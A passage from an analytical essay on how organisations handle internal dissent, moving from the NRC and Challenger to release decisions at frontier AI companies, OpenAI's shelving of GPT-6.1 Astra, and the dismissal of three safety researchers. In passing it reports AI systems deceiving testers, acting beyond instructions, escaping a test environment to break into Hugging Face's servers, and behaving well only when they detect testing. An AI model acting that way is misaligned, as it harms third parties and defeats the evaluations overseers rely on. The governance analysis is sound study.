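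None of this measures how often the NRC punished anyone. Harrison interviewed managers, staff who had volunteered, and staff whom others had recommended. People with a grievance are more likely to volunteer, which would exaggerate the problem, but those most afraid of retaliation may have stayed away, which would hide it. Employees decide whether to object based on what they expect to happen, so a false belief that dissent ruins careers suppresses it as much as a true one. An agency would have to correct the false belief differently, by publishing what happened to past dissenters instead of disciplining managers.

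### Quicker answers

Answering every objection in full takes a lot of staff time, and some objections don't warrant it. Harrison recommended letting managers settle a differing opinion without a panel if it repeated an old issue, contained nothing new, and had already been thoroughly reviewed. In July 2023 the NRC introduced a rapid resolution process and a "Tiger Team" (NRC, 2023). In Harrison's proposal, this team was a group of respected experts who would assess each opinion at the start. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends going further by adding more ways to resolve opinions without escalating them and scaling the response to each opinion's importance for safety.

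Faster answers could encourage dissent, since few people want to spend a year on an objection. But a valid objection could be wrongly dismissed as an old issue. On the night before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly presented a chart unchanged from an earlier briefing because it still applied. By then, O-ring erosion was being described in flight reviews as another instance of a familiar problem that was "not of concern". A hurried manager could easily have dismissed his objection as a repeat. The new information was the weather forecast, which wasn't on that chart. A screening rule would be safer if it required reviewers to consider what had changed in the circumstances as well as what was new in the objection, and if someone other than the manager whose decision was being challenged applied it.

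### A right, an answer and a protected career

A dissent procedure can include up to three safeguards, though organisations often present it as one. Staff may have a right to object, someone may have a duty to answer them, and the objectors' pay and careers may be independent of the people they oppose.

| | Right to object | Duty to answer | Independent pay and career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | Yes, in meetings | No | No |
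| NASA engineers on a project today | Yes, in writing | Yes | No |
| NASA's technical authorities | Yes | Yes | Funding independent of the project |
| NRC staff | Yes, in writing | Yes | No, but a promise of protection |

A duty to answer objections and career protection for the people who raise them may each achieve little without the other. In an invented example, an engineer would give 100 hours of her own time to stop a bad decision, and an objection takes 15 hours to write. If managers can ignore it, it has a 10% chance of succeeding, so objecting is worth only 10 hours to her and she keeps quiet, even if her career is protected. A duty to answer raises the chance to 30% and the value to 30 hours. But if she also sees a 5% risk of losing a promotion worth 600 hours to her, that risk adds 30 hours to the 15 she would spend writing, and she still keeps quiet. With both a duty to answer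 and career protection, she would spend 15 hours for an expected gain of 30, so she objects.

The Challenger disaster is good evidence that a right to object isn't enough to stop a launch. Thiokol's engineers spoke freely, and NASA's managers said they would respect a refusal, yet the launch went ahead. The right may still have helped, since without it the engineers might not have got even a temporary delay. Nobody has compared similar projects with and without a formal right to object, so the effect of the right itself is unknown.

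The case for a duty to answer is somewhat better. At the FDA, a manager who decides against the recommendation in a staff member's differing opinion must write a memo explaining why. According to Harrison's comparison, the agency's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible. That before-and-after evidence has no control group and doesn't show whether the FDA made better decisions about drugs. The Challenger testimony suggests that a written answer can also help an objection reach people above a manager who would prefer to contain it. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he wouldn't have launched had he known of the 53°F recommendation. His testimony may reflect hindsight, but he and his superiors couldn't have acted on an objection they hadn't heard.

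The only evidence from these agencies for independent pay and careers is testimony. NRC employees' fears and Thiokol's dependence on NASA for business both suggest that such independence would help. NASA's technical authorities have had it for years, at least from project budgets, but Starliner involved too many other problems to show how much difference the authorities made.

An agency could adopt all three safeguards and still leave the burden of proof on the objector. A manager who is required to answer a dissent can reply that the engineer hasn't proved the seal will fail, even if the engineer's job is secure. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the manager to present evidence that the seal will hold at the forecast temperature, and to postpone the launch if there isn't any.

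## Decisions to release frontier AI models

The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, largely decide for themselves whether to release them. The US government reviews some models before release and may get access for up to 30 days, but companies take part voluntarily and the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework for these reviews, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Someone who thinks a model is unsafe therefore has to persuade people inside the company, under rules the company wrote.

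### Who recommends and who decides

At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews each major model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the group works from two reports. One covers what the model can do in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself), and the other covers the safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then decides.

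The group can't "filibuster" a release by refusing to finish its review, because the framework lets OpenAI's leadership decide without it. The board of directors can reverse leadership's decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (Peters, 2024) reported that the committee would have authority to delay launches. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later made oversight by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure, according to Fortune (2025). The agreements also require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

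OpenAI's framework has no rule on voting within the advisory group. The chair makes "any final decisions needed", so the group could recommend a release even if the chair were the only member in favour. OpenAI must document the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework doesn't require a record of who disagreed. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, but it might not show whether any members dissented.

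Leadership also appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year and need leadership's approval to serve again, so a member who often objects must seek reappointment from the people whose plans she has delayed. The group is supposed to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That makes sense when choosing between two equally good safeguards, but it means a member who wants a long delay has to explain why a smaller measure wouldn't be enough.

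The burden of proof is better placed than it was on the night before the Challenger launch. The group recommends release when it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, so the people who want the release have to supply the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European rules, adds that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it couldn't rule out that they did. It also requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk. It too has no rule on votes or dissents, and it refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who decides.

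Anthropic's arrangements have changed more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who informed the board before going ahead. Staff could report breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the early versions committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. A commitment like that helps an objector, who only has to show that the condition for a pause has been met.

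In February 2026 Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which now relies more on published Risk Reports. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has been able since April to request an outside review of these reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The July version of the policy has sections on how reviewers are selected and what they can see. Outside reviewers have less goodwill to lose than staff, but those who hope for more work still need the company's approval.

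The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case for any model that reaches certain capabilities. A safety case is a written argument that the model's risks are acceptable, and a corporate governance body has to find it adequate before general release. The framework names three councils that might review the company's plans but doesn't explain how they reach decisions.

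| | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (February 2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, in written reports | Staff, in a safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Rule on votes | None, the chair settles disputes | None | None |
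| Duty to record dissents | None | None | None |
| Does one member's objection delay release? | Not automatically | Not automatically | Not automatically |

The companies may well take votes and keep minutes that they don't publish. But without those records, an outsider can't calculate willingness to dissent (d) for any company.

### How OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). Two weeks before, it had paused some model work over safety concerns (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model.

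Researchers had raised concerns about a new OpenAI model during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

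None of these accounts identifies who recommended shelving the model, who made the decision, or whether anyone wanted to release it. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or a delegate, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. But the framework treats deception only as a sign that safeguards against a misbehaving model may be inadequate, not as one of the three areas it tracks. The 2026 document lists deception under "loss of control", with risk levels that OpenAI calls exploratory. The advisory group may have led the decision, or Jain's department may have stopped the release before the group met.

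Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision to scrap the model but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed the decision and said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out in the same piece that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

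The case shows that concerns from inside a company can end in a cancelled release, even when the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. It is weaker evidence that people at OpenAI can easily dissent. Poor test scores give an objector ready-made grounds, so objecting takes little effort. Leadership had also just paused other work for similar reasons, which made caution less awkward to recommend. A member would find it much harder to object to a model that had passed its tests but still worried her. Cancelled launches make the news, but a failed objection to such a model would probably leave no public trace.

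### Three dismissals and a letter

On 1 October, three days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*). On 9 October, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

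Korbak, Wang and Balesni had by then written to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes a different situation for each of them.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He told Chan's readers in a post on X that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, though he considered that communication his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for such investigations while he was working on this one.

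Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice problems. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

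Wang's case involved an inbox that an executive had given her access to for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident. The letter says she reported this to the executive within minutes.

The letter also denies that the three leaked information to the press, and mentions rumours about a board memo that nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. It asks OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

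These accounts conflict, and neither side has published evidence that would show which is right. A company has legitimate reasons to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to explain the dismissals in detail. The three have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct as normal. Neither account describes any of them as a member of the Safety Advisory Group or as having voted against a release, and the dismissals happening close to the GPT-6.1 decision isn't evidence of a connection. They therefore can't be counted as a case of a company punishing dissent on a committee.

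They may still make everyone who remains expect dissent to do more damage to their careers. In an invented example, an employee would lose $2 million in unvested shares if OpenAI dismissed her. If she thinks that discussing a worrying test result with an outside evaluator carries a 0.1% risk of dismissal, the expected cost is $2,000. If recent events make her think the risk is 2%, the expected cost rises to $40,000. As at the NRC, that expectation can deter her even if it is wrong.

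Unclear rules make this worse. Korbak and colleagues write that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". An employee who can't tell which conversations the company allows may avoid all of them, including those it would have welcomed. At first, this might affect the advisory group's evidence more than its votes, since the group would hear less of what outside evaluators know.

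Some researchers, by contrast, have a great deal of bargaining power. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) summarises an Axios report that leading researchers openly criticise their employers and influence company policy. Some have had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and considerable freedom to speak in public. If a rival's offer would replace 90% of what the employee in the example stands to lose, her expected cost falls from $40,000 to $4,000. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development, so public positions on safety were evidently not rare. But companies compete to hire these people, whereas a contractor who reviews outputs has no such offers, and a junior tester may not either.

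OpenAI could test whether the dismissals discouraged dissent by comparing employees who regularly work with outside organisations to those who don't. If the first group started to raise fewer concerns after October and the second didn't, fear of being dismissed for outside contact would be a likely reason. OpenAI could then use an anonymous survey to check whether the first group simply had fewer concerns.

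### Doubts among staff

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the companies' internal discussions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. Some of those people thought humans could keep control of much more capable models, and others wanted to pause training new ones. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

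The interviews show that people inside both companies disagree about release, but not how many do, since reporters hear more from people with complaints. They also don't show that anyone suppressed an objection. An employee could have argued her case fully inside the company, lost, and then spoken to Axios.

Some staff have also expressed doubts under their own names. In September Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote on social media that there was a nonzero chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. A general warning like Hubinger's is easier to make than an objection to a particular launch, because it doesn't threaten to delay a colleague's work.

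Researchers told Axios that models can recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, which would make it harder to object to a launch. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is unsafe, an unsafe model fails its tests 80% of the time, and a safe one always passes. A pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 8%. If half of the unsafe models that would have failed instead notice the test and behave well, a pass lowers it only to about 20%. A reviewer then has good reason to object to a model that has passed every test, but she has no failed test to cite as evidence.

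### Polling staff on a threshold

A company can ask its staff what they think a model can do. Anthropic did this in early 2026, when its models had begun to score too well on automated tests for those tests to rule out a dangerous level of ability in AI research. In its system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that improvements to the model's tools could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

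The system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reports a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that clarifying conversations with respondents would have lowered these numbers, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold any.

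Anthropic had a fair reason to clarify, because people can easily understand "replace a researcher" in different ways. Someone with an easier standard in mind will say yes too readily. But a company that questions only those who said yes will miss anyone who said no too readily because they had a harder standard in mind.

Suppose 20 people answer the question, and five of them would say yes if they understood it properly. One of those five and three of the other 15 misread it and give the opposite answer, so seven people say yes. If the company then talks only to those seven and clears up every misreading, it counts four yes answers. If it talks to all 20, it gets the correct count of five.

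A follow-up also lets an employee guess which answer is less trouble, because her manager asks her to explain a yes while her colleagues' notes pass without comment. If one of the four then changes her answer for that reason, the count falls to three. One answer takes more work than the other, as it does for the Home Office caseworkers who must explain only their rejections. Anthropic could avoid the problem by questioning everybody, or an equal random sample of each group, and by publishing the counts from before and after the conversations. It did report the unrevised numbers for Mythos Preview, which at least let readers see the disagreement.

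### The vote against Axon's drone

An advisory body can object clearly and still have no effect. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, the police equipment maker, considered a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser, for use where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against the trial, according to the members who later resigned.

A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. This was a much wider use than the one the board had rejected. Axon paused the project after the board publicly objected, but the nine members still resigned.

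The members of Axon's ethics board seem to have had little trouble dissenting from one another or from the company. They worked elsewhere, and two-thirds of them voted no. But they could not make the company wait for their answer, and making dissent easy achieves little when the decision-maker can ignore the vote. OpenAI's advisory group is in a similar position on paper, because leadership can decide without it, although OpenAI's board of directors can reverse decisions, which Axon's ethics board never could.

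The public objection and the resignations worked better than the vote. But they depended on members who could bear the consequences of leaving, and on a plan striking enough for newspapers to cover.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of AI developers from retaliation. It covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes an employee who sits on a release committee. The act doesn't mention outside advisers.

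The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk involves very large harm, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

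Some objections made inside a committee would qualify for protection. If a member has good grounds for thinking that a model could help someone release a deadly virus, and writes this to the executive in charge, the Act should protect her even if she never contacts the government. If the company then dismisses her and she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. At Thiokol, the burden of proof fell on the engineers who objected, although it concerned the launch and not their jobs.

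Most objections are more modest, such as that the testers had too little time or that a model misleads users more often than it should. The concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, as Jain described them, might not have met the Act's standard, because deception in ordinary tasks isn't a specific danger of mass death. A member who votes no for such reasons has to rely on general employment law and her colleagues' good sense. OpenAI's internal policy has a similar gap. It invites employees to report violations of the framework, but a release can follow every step and still be a mistake.

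The Act also doesn't cover the conduct at issue in the OpenAI dismissals. METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company, so the Act doesn't protect reports made to it. In their letter, the three researchers ask for clearer rules on outside contact and don't accuse OpenAI of breaking the Act.

The European Union's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. This again protects people who report lawbreaking more than people who disagree with a judgement. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses disagreement more directly. It asks signatories to let staff challenge decisions about serious risks without retaliation, and lists anonymous surveys as one way to check whether staff feel able to do so. A company could run such a survey after each release decision to test whether its committee's votes overstate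 how much the members agree.
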